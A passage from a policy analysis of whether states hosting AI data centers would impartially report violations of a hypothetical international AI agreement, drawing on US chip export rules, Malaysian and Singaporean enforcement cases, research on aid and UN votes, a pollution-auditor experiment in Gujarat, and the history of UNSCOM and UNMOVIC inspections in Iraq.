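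Chip controls are only partly comparable to an AI agreement. The United States, as the provider of the chips, wants violations exposed because the suspects are usually Chinese companies or people who smuggle for them. An AI agreement would sometimes require a state to expose the provider's own companies. The chip cases can show whether states favor Washington when it wants help against a rival, but they are much weaker evidence of whether those states would report an American firm.

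A state that helps Washington may be doing it a favor, applying its own law, or protecting an industry that needs American chips. An official who opens a crate of servers at a port does the same thing whatever the state's motive.

### The American rule of November 2026

For years a Chinese company could rent restricted American chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. So before November 2026, American controls did not stop a foreign data center from renting chips to customers who would have needed a license to buy them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

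The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 19 and has two controls, one based on the customer and the other on the destination. Under the first, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. These places include China and Hong Kong. Under the second, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers chips especially likely to be diverted to China.

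American companies are exempt from the second control if the exporter reports the shipment, but not from the first. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore bring in chips for its own use but needs a license to bring them in for a large Chinese customer.

| Who runs the site in Malaysia | Main customers | License needed for new advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Malaysian or American | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
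| American company | Chinese, above the threshold | Yes |
| Malaysian company | Malaysian or American | Yes, because of the location |
| Malaysian company | Chinese, above the threshold | Yes, because of both location and customer |
| Chinese company | Anyone | Yes, and an older rule already required one |

Operators can't avoid the rule by changing customers. An operator that bought chips to serve a Malaysian bank would need a license if it later began renting most of them to a Chinese AI company. Sites already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop shows visitors.

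"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Export officials calculate a chip's score by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. Each site in the imaginary state would have 5,000 such chips, almost seven times as many.

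The threshold is low compared with the one in the first section's example. If the 750 chips did useful work 40 percent of the time, they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese customer could therefore need an American license for a cluster that posed little threat to an AI agreement that limited runs to that size. An American customer nearby with 5,000 chips could be halfway through a forbidden run without drawing any scrutiny under the chip rule.

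The rule does usefully resemble the proposed agreements in that its threshold, as Morrison Foerster explain, also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. An operator could not stay under it by giving a Chinese customer 400 chips in each of two linked buildings. The Bureau has thus at least tried to solve the problem of two data centers that train one model together.

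### What operators have to find out

Under the rule, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must themselves investigate who their customers are, including who owns or controls them indirectly. For example, a cloud company in Johor, the Malaysian state where many data centers cluster, must find out whether a customer with a Singapore address has a parent company in Shenzhen.

A national authority could make good use of such records, but they would be lopsided. They would identify large Chinese customers and show roughly how much computing power each could use, though not what the chips computed. The rule gives operators no similar reason to investigate a customer from California or Kuala Lumpur once they are sure that nobody in China owns it. Inspectors who relied on these files under an AI agreement would be better able to check Chinese customers than others, so even honest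 inspectors would find more Chinese violations than American ones.

Under the rule, host governments are mainly targets of pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and says they might face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the American control system. It may also blacklist the companies involved.

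In the reporting model from the previous section, such penalties make it worse to be caught hiding a violation, so they should make governments report more. But they could also discourage reporting. A government that discovers a large smuggling ring also learns that it failed to stop one, and it may doubt that Washington will give it credit for honesty. It may therefore think it safer not to look, even though someone else could find the ring.

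The Biden administration had tried a friendlier approach in October 2024, when it created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive American chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to hand over detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". Giving that assurance may encourage the government to supervise the site. It may also discourage the government from reporting problems honestly, because doing so would show that its assurance was wrong.

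### A rule that keeps changing

Washington has also repeatedly changed what it wants host states to police. In January 2025 it published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the system. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China itself to case-by-case review. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that chips for Chinese-owned companies still needed a license wherever those companies were located. The November rule was the fifth announcement about chip controls in 22 months.

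The latest rule had as much to do with politics in Washington as with events in Asia. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had resigned days earlier. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never before seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written.

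This makes it harder to judge host states. A Malaysian official who ignored a Chinese company's rented chips in October 2026 was not obviously being lenient, since renting them out was generally legal under American rules too. (Morrison Foerster notes that some of the Bureau's current claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.) An AI agreement would at least give inspectors a text that no party could rewrite alone.

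### Malaysia

Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips. After allegations of smuggling, it began requiring a permit in July 2025 to send American ones out of the country, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The permit helps customs officers catch chips being shipped abroad, but it does not stop a company in Beijing from using chips in Johor over a network.

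Malaysian law doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users either. Teoh reports that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that half is probably ordinary computing, but if only a tenth of it powered AI chips, at 2 kilowatts each, that would be enough for 35,000 chips, more than 45 times the American threshold.

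Nvidia was stricter than the Malaysian government. It required its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. So for a while, Nvidia probably had the best records of who was using American chips in Malaysia.

A case involving Megaspeed quickly changed the Malaysian government's behavior in November 2026. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips, and American officials suspect it of diverting some to China. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rented space in local data centers. On November 10 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later the ministry said that its visits to the data centers had not cleared anybody. It was now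 checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country.

Within a week, on November 18, Johari said that data centers should comply with the new American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The ministry would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Johari also asked the United States to explain how the rule applied to services that data centers provide to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day parliament heard that customs and other enforcement agencies would help to review chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports,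 says deputy minister*, 2026).

Malaysian officials had shown little public interest in Speedmatrix until the scandal broke and Washington tightened its rules. American pressure may explain why they then acted, but Malaysia also had its own reasons to hurry. Data centers accounted for 43.9 percent of all the investment it approved in the first half of 2026. After the scandal, lenders paused about half of the financing deals for new projects, according to bankers who spoke to Teoh, and YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. The government might have ordered the customs review to reassure the banks even if it cared nothing for American approval.

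The same domestic interest also gives Malaysian officials a reason to go easy on Chinese users, because some Malaysian projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies, as *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) points out. Even without threats from Beijing, officials can see that if a strict inspection drove these customers to another country, local landlords would lose the rent and local banks might not get their loans back. China's public objection that chip controls stretch the idea of national security too far also gives officials a respectable argument for leniency.

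Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia accepts an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia will not impose such limits on companies from China or elsewhere, and that if China set a similar condition for its own companies, that would be a matter for the companies.

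Anwar was talking about factories, but the same principle could easily be applied to data centers. Under it, each power may set terms for its own companies, and Malaysia will not apply one power's terms to the other's companies. This is even-handed foreign policy, but it would be a poor basis for inspections. Suppose the American and Chinese sites in the imaginary state each hid 3,000 chips, and only Washington had told its companies to declare theirs. A state that followed Anwar's principle would pursue the American company and leave the Chinese one alone, although both had hidden the same number of chips. An AI agreement would need one set of duties for every operator, and Malaysia would have to accept those duties as its own.

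### Singapore

Singapore is far richer than the states that AI capacity-building is meant for, and its police and courts are better equipped than most. It is a useful case because it has taken people to court and has been unusually clear about whose law it is enforcing. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it will not let companies use fraud to evade them, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

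In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. The ministry says that no other country had asked them to. Later that month prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation. In July 2026 four companies faced similar charges over servers that went to Malaysia and might have contained Nvidia chips, and the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Prosecutors also added fraud and money laundering charges against four people (Hsiao, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, 2026).

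The crime in these cases is lying to the seller, not sending chips to China. On paper the law is impartial, since deceiving Huawei to buy its servers would be just as illegal. But American sellers have to ask where their chips will end up, because American law restricts who may have them. A buyer has little reason to lie to a seller who doesn't ask. A neutral fraud law will therefore produce cases about American chips and Chinese users for as long as only American sellers ask, even if Singapore's police enforce it fairly.

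Megaspeed's own case has gone differently so far. American officials began investigating the company in 2024, and in June 2025 they checked its Singapore premises in person with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list that year. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang, one of Megaspeed's key officers, and barred Huang from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

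The United States emphasizes the joint check, while Singapore complained on November 12 that it had received "limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. They may both be right, since officials can visit an office together without sharing their files. In late November the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's own investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

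Singapore's police have not charged Megaspeed. They would probably have found a reason to by now if they simply did what Washington wanted. Their restraint suggests that they were applying their own law, which requires evidence of a crime in Singapore, but it could also reflect a wish to protect a large local business. It also isn't clear which provider a lenient decision would have favored. Megaspeed was both a major customer of Nvidia, an American company, and a suspected route to China, so in 2025 the police might have left it alone to please either Nvidia or Beijing.

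### Telling the motives apart

Each of these actions fits more than one motive.

| Action | Sign that it was for Washington | Sign of another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's export permits, July 2025 | They cover American chips and followed smuggling allegations | Malaysia let Chinese rentals continue |
| Malaysia's review of shipments, November 2026 | It began amid an American scandal and new American rules | Lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for new data centers |
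| Singapore's fraud cases, 2025 and 2026 | The United States was already investigating possible diversion to a Chinese AI company | Police say they acted without a request, under general fraud law |
| Singapore's handling of Megaspeed, 2025 and 2026 | Officials from both countries checked the company together | Police found no offence |

Timing gives a little evidence of whether a state is acting because America asked. If it usually acts within days of an American request and otherwise does nothing, the request is probably the cause. Malaysia's November review looks more like this than Singapore's 2025 investigation does, although Malaysia said it had received no formal request. Outsiders would learn more from the requests themselves, but governments normally keep them secret. A state could make its impartiality easier to believe by publishing how many complaints it received from each government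 and how many of them it investigated.

Cost is another clue, because a government that enforces a rule at its own expense is less likely to be acting from domestic interest. Malaysia could lose a great deal of Chinese business by enforcing the November rule strictly. If it still does so for several years, fear of losing American chips will be a better explanation than it is today. The first real test is the February deadline for sites that already serve large Chinese customers to obtain the licenses they need to continue.

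The best evidence would be how a government responds to a Chinese complaint about an American company. One government might investigate 80 percent of all credible complaints, while another investigates 80 percent of Washington's and 20 percent of Beijing's. As long as only Washington complains, their records will look the same. None of the Malaysian or Singaporean cases began with such a complaint, so they don't show whether either government is impartial or favors the United States.

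An AI agreement would produce such complaints, because China could accuse an American company of hiding a training run in Johor. The Malaysian ministry would have to decide whether the Chinese evidence justified visiting the site, while Malaysia's whole industry was still waiting for American chip licenses.

### When American help does not bring enforcement

Dependence on a provider does not reliably make states do what it wants. Malaysia's data centers need American chips, and Google alone has a $15 billion project in the country, according to Anwar, yet Malaysia did not police the chips closely from the start. It did not require permits until July 2025, never made operators disclose their users, and as late as November 2026 was not investigating a company that Nvidia had refused to supply since 2025.

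Large amounts of equipment can move undetected. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, a common number for AI servers, that is more than 7,300 chips, which is more than either site in the imaginary state contains. The company at the center of the Huang controversy also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. A company's audit of its own stock is better than nothing, but an inspectorate would want to choose the auditors itself.

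Several explanations fit Malaysia's slowness. Officials may have wanted to keep Chinese customers, or they may have lacked the staff to check more than a hundred projects. They may also have judged that Washington did not care much, since American pressure was weak and inconsistent for much of this period. If the last explanation is right, a provider's influence depends on what it is asking for at the time as well as on how badly the state needs its help. The American government could then ignore a violation by an American company without silencing anyone in Kuala Lumpur, just by not asking Malaysia to act.

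Singapore's complaint points to a more ordinary problem, which is that a provider may not share what it knows. Singapore's police had the power and apparently the will to investigate, but they say they got little information from the United States, which had been following Megaspeed since 2024. American agencies may have wanted to protect their sources, or may not have trusted Singapore with them. Whatever the reason, a provider that holds the best records can affect what a host state finds by choosing which ones to share. Under an AI agreement, it might share evidence about its rival's customers more quickly than evidence about its own.

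Washington can also enforce its rules without the host government. A Malaysian banker told Teoh that no lender will finance a company once the United States starts investigating it. Nvidia can refuse to sell, and the Commerce Department can blacklist a firm in Singapore without asking a Singaporean court. These measures work quickly, and they frightened Malaysia's data center industry more than anything Malaysian officials had done. But they punish whomever Washington chooses to suspect, so a data center owner who had seen them used would have good reason to keep better records on Chinese customers than on American ones.

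## Does aid change how recipient governments vote and auditors report?

Aid can shift how governments vote at the United Nations, though usually not by much. Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect the auditor's report far more. The chip cases in Malaysia and Singapore were few, and each had several possible motives. By contrast, research on UN votes covers more than a hundred countries over decades, and an experiment on auditing in India included hundreds of factories. None of this research concerns AI, so it is relevant only as far as reporting an inspection finding resembles casting a vote or auditing a factory.

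### Did the aid buy the votes?

Suppose one country receives $100 million a year from the United States and votes with it 60 percent of the time in the UN General Assembly. Another receives $20 million and votes with it 30 percent of the time. The aid may have bought the first country's votes, or the United States may prefer to help countries that already agree with it. Or a new government in the first country may have wanted closer ties, and so changed the country's votes and asked for more aid in the same year.

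There is some evidence that votes attract aid. Kamanga (2025), in *Diplomatic Leverage and Political Signaling*, found that among 93 developing countries, voting with the United States helped predict how much aid rich donors promised. In Luongo's (2024) model, governments that agree with a donor sometimes hide it so that the donor will offer them aid to change their minds. Consistent with this model, countries that more often failed to vote in the General Assembly tended to receive more aid later. Kamanga and Luongo disagree about which behavior donors reward, but if either is right, a link between aid and votes does not prove that the aid came first.

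Agreement rates also depend on how the donor votes. If the United States starts to oppose resolutions it used to support, its agreement with Kenya falls even if Kenya votes as before. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, reports that other countries have sided with the United States in about 35 percent of General Assembly votes since 1983, and that changes in American policy explain more of the variation than changes in other countries' votes. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026) makes the same point about recent figures that seem to show countries moving toward China.

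Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing countries in the same year, when all of them face the same American votes. They can also follow each country over time, which removes the effect of any lasting friendship with the donor. But a change of government could still alter both a country's votes and the aid it receives. To rule that out, researchers need something that makes a country's vote more valuable to the donor, or its need for money more urgent, for reasons unrelated to the country's opinions.

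### What a Security Council seat is worth

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) studies an event of this kind, temporary membership of the Council. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve for two years and cannot immediately run again, so they leave on schedule whatever their policies. Their votes also become more valuable if a war breaks out during their term, which no government can plan for when it starts campaigning for a seat. The paper compares American aid to the same developing countries when they were on and off the Council between 1946 and 2001.

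A Council seat raised a country's American aid by an average of 59 percent, or about $16 million a year. The increase began in the year of the country's election, peaked in its second year as a member and had mostly disappeared a year later. Members got essentially no extra aid in years when the Council was seldom in the news, but about 170 percent more, or $45 million, in the third of years when it was in the news most. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which had always had an American head, also gave members 63 percent more in those years, although a Council seat gives a country no power over UNICEF's budget.

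These estimates are rough. The 59 percent average is statistically consistent with anything from no increase to an increase of about 150 percent. The estimated increase for busy years fell to about 40 percent when the researchers excluded years in which a country received no aid. But the timing is hard to explain without politics, since a country does not stop being poor when its term ends.

Kuziemko and Werker measured how much aid Washington gave. They did not try to measure its effect on votes, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the aid. Governments also tend to avoid votes they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorize the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote. The results therefore show that American officials acted as if aid could influence votes, but not how often it did. Officials could also use aid to punish governments, as when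 Yemen lost American aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

If providers treated inspections the same way, they might take little interest in a state's national authority for years, then become generous or threatening when its inspectors were close to finding an important violation. An inspectorate that looked only at the average aid a state received would miss this.

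China does not seem to reward Security Council members in the same way. *Strategies of a rising power*, a study of Chinese finance and international organizations, finds no link between a temporary seat and money from China, and suggests that Beijing seeks influence in regional organizations instead. It also finds no evidence that Chinese banks act as Beijing's agents. If that is right, the minister in the earlier example may have had less reason to worry about a Chinese bank's loan for the power grid.

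### American aid and the General Assembly

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, studied the votes of 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. They separated aid by type because a donor may find some types easier to use as a reward. They found that American aid brought recipients' votes closer to those of the United States, mainly through grants and general budget support, which is money a government can spend more or less as it likes. They found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors and Japan.

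If the type of aid matters this much, most American AI help may win less agreement than the same amount of cash would, because a government cannot spend a loan guarantee on teachers' salaries. But a government may care more about a large data center than about an ordinary aid project, and the study's data end long before anyone was building data centers for AI.

The result for the other donors suggests that aid does not automatically make governments loyal. A donor probably also has to want their votes and let them know it. This fits the case of Malaysia, which needed American chips all along but acted mostly when Washington was pressing hard. The causal problem remains, though, because Washington could have given its most flexible aid to governments it expected to become friendlier anyway.

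### Chinese finance and the General Assembly

AidData's *Diplomacy and aid in Africa* describes an analysis by The Economist which found that African countries that receive more Chinese aid are more likely to vote with China. This is only a correlation, and there is good reason to suspect that it arises partly because China gives more aid to countries that vote with it. *Shifting political influence?* (Steinwand, 2024) reviews work by Axel Dreher and other researchers, who found that China's cheapest, most aid-like finance follows its foreign policy, particularly on Taiwan, while the larger, more commercial part mainly follows economic interests.

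Commercial finance is therefore a better test, because China is less likely to give it as a reward for friendship. Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that commercial finance also brought recipients' votes closer to China's, although Steinwand notes that this was true only of democracies. Much of China's AI offer is also commercial, so a purchase from Huawei may have political effects even if both sides call it business.

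### When a borrower cannot pay

Most studies cover one donor, but many recipient states take help from both sides. Steinwand compares the influence of Chinese and Western lenders when a country that owes more to China falls behind on its debts. China seldom writes off such loans. Western governments and the International Monetary Fund can offer relief and new money, but they hesitate if the money would only repay China. A government in trouble therefore has a reason to please the West, even if China has lent it more.

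The study covers 26 low-income countries from 1990 to 2020. It scores each country's voting record on a scale where China stood at −1.65 and the United States at 2.71 in 2020. In a typical case, a country owed China about 73 percent of its combined debt to China and the West, and its unpaid debts grew by $69 million. Its votes then moved 0.31 points toward the United States, or about 7 percent of the distance between the two powers. Countries that owed more to the West showed no clear shift when they fell behind.

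Debt crises are useful here because they often begin with a stronger dollar or higher American interest rates, which don't depend on how a poor country votes. Politics could still affect which countries default. For example, if China quietly rescued its closest friends, the countries that defaulted would be less friendly to it. Steinwand thinks any bias is probably in the opposite direction, and a second test based on movements in the dollar gave a similar but less certain result. Another difficulty is that China was not a large lender for much of the period. In the raw averages, countries that owed more to China voted closer to the West, even when they had few overdue debts.

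The finding suggests that a state is most careful not to offend whoever it needs help from next. If a Chinese loan paid for one of the imaginary state's data centers ten years ago, and its government is now asking Western lenders for a bailout, it might be stricter with the Chinese-supplied site than with the American-supplied one. An inspectorate that judged the risk of bias by adding up past aid would expect the government to be more lenient with the Chinese-supplied site.

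### The auditors of Gujarat

Voting is still very different from inspecting. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured and reported pollution. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting plants had to send the regulator a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the readings.

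The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system that ran for two years. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random, and a common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

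The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked some of these plants' readings too, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A common fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
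| Violations that auditors reported | About 35% | About 86% |

The last row follows from the published results if auditors rarely reported readings as over the legal limit when they were under it. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were over the limit in the rechecks, but auditors reported only about 16 percent as over it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. For fine particles from boilers, for example, auditors reported 73 percent of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the rechecks.

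Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. An auditor could be truthful at one plant and misleading at another in the same season, depending on who was paying and whether anyone might check, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of those against plants just above it. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average reduction also partly reflects a few extremely dirty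 plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one auditors might have learned to collude with the people who rechecked them. Still, the experiment shows that a package of reforms can make auditors much more honest. Assigning inspectors at random, in particular, might also make AI inspections more honest.

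### Are inspection reports more like votes or audits?

Votes in the General Assembly are public, so a donor can see immediately whether it got what it wanted. A government can usually trade its vote with little harm to itself, because most resolutions are only recommendations and nobody can prove that a vote was wrong. A government that hides a forbidden training run takes a bigger risk, because it weakens an agreement that is supposed to protect its own people and may get caught if a second team of inspectors recounts the chips.

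These differences suggest that aid should influence inspection reports less than it influences votes. But secrecy makes reports easier to influence, because a government that withholds a finding may never have to defend its decision in public. Some findings also depend partly on judgment, as votes do. For example, 8 million unexplained chip-hours could be judged a violation or poor bookkeeping, and a minister who wanted to please a provider could easily choose poor bookkeeping. Votes on an inspectorate's own board, such as India's vote on Iran's nuclear program, fall somewhere between inspection reports and other votes.

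The Gujarat auditors did much the same kind of work as inspectors, but they were paid by the party they were inspecting. A provider is in that position only when its own companies are under inspection. If the United States paid part of the authority's budget, the authority would have a reason to go easy on the American-supplied site but not on the Chinese-supplied one. Washington might even pay extra for a thorough search of the Chinese-supplied site. The experiment therefore suggests that inspectors would be lenient toward whoever pays them, not that aid makes them lenient in general.

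The pressure should usually be weaker than it was in Gujarat, even at the provider's own sites. A plant in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, but a company cannot replace a country's national authority.

The closest parallel would be a rule that let data centers hire their own certified auditors. Suppose the American company did this, while the authority sent randomly assigned inspectors to the Chinese-supplied site and had others recheck their work. If each site had 100 violations and both groups behaved like the auditors in Gujarat, they would report 35 violations at the American company's site and 86 at the Chinese-supplied one.

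### How large a bias to expect

The studies suggest that aid would leave most of a recipient state's reports unchanged. It would affect them most when inspectors found something serious at a provider's site, the government urgently needed that provider's next decision to go its way, and nobody else could recheck the evidence. Reports might then favor the provider whose help the state needed next, even if the other provider had given it more in the past.

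None of the studies measures the effect of aid on a national authority's reports. The voting research supports a modest average effect on governments, but a 7 percent move along a voting scale does not mean that a government would hide 7 percent of violations. Gujarat shows that the effect on reports can be very large when the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector. If Gujarat's two reporting rates are a rough guide, the gap in reporting between two sites could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50 percentage points. With ordinary aid to a government, the gap should normally be much nearer the bottom of that range.

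A small average bias could still do serious damage. Suppose aid led a state to hide one violation in fifty, and that one was a forbidden training run while the other forty-nine were late declarations. The state would have reported 98 percent of its violations but failed in its main duty under the agreement. The Security Council evidence suggests that a provider would also try hardest to influence the report on a violation as serious as the training run.

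## What happened when earlier inspections relied on interested parties?

Inspectors have often relied on staff, money or evidence from parties with a stake in the result. In some cases this help badly damaged the inspectors' reputation, and in others the inspectors used it to reach findings that embarrassed the helper. The four cases here concern weapons and telephone networks rather than AI, and they are too few to show how often such help goes wrong. But three of them involve actual inspectors, unlike the research on UN votes.

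### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometers. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that this happened, and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to deal with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM began without an approved budget or permanent posts, so governments lent it nearly all of its staff and kept paying their salaries.

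UNSCOM spent between $25 million and $30 million in cash a year, mostly from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil sales. Governments also lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much, according to UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission*, so roughly two-thirds of its resources were on loan. Individual contributions did not have to be expensive, and a minister told parliament that the experts Britain provided for free cost it between £0.5 million and £1.2 million a year (Hansard, 1998).

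The loans had advantages. Many countries sent their best people in the early years, and the first team was in Iraq within two months, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. UNSCOM went on to account for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, according to a UN panel's review, Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. UNSCOM also uncovered a biological weapons program that Iraq had hidden until 1995.

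Iraq complained throughout that the inspectors were gathering intelligence for a few hostile governments, and for a time it banned Americans from the teams. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story: at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the material about banned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same services guarded both the weapons and the regime.

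A second story, in March, was worse for UNSCOM. In 1996 American technicians had set up a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its office in Baghdad. The Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, UNSCOM had not known. The White House declined to comment, and two successive heads of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, denied knowing of such an operation.

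Former UNSCOM staff disagreed about who controlled the eavesdropping they knew about. Ekeus said the UN inspectors had run it. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, agreed about the early years but said the United States took it over in April 1998 with Butler's approval, according to a newspaper report reposted by Global Policy Forum. Ritter said the Americans could listen remotely by that July. CBS News noted that he made other claims, not all of which he proved.

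Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the spying stories appeared, so the stories did not cause the inspections to stop. But they made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999)).

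There is little sign that American help made UNSCOM's findings wrong. UNSCOM's successor later confirmed that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons, some of them under UNSCOM's supervision. But the United States used the inspectors' access for its own purposes, which gave Iraq a defensible reason to refuse them. An operator in the imaginary state could make the same complaint if the national authority checked its data center with monitoring software that also reported to a foreign government.

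### What UNMOVIC changed

Before the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, it asked a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim how to restart inspections. Although 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, it advised the UN to employ inspectors directly wherever it could, find an independent source of money, and take intelligence from governments without giving any back.

The new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), adopted most of this. Its staff became UN employees, who may not seek or receive instructions from any government. It could accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval. According to the organizational plan (United Nations (2000)), only the chairman and one office received intelligence from governments. That office could tell a government what sort of information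 would be useful but could not pass on what inspectors had seen.

Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. Iraq therefore paid for its own inspection, as the plants in Gujarat did. But the money went through a UN-controlled account, and Iraq, unlike the plants, could not choose the inspectors, set their fees or dismiss them.

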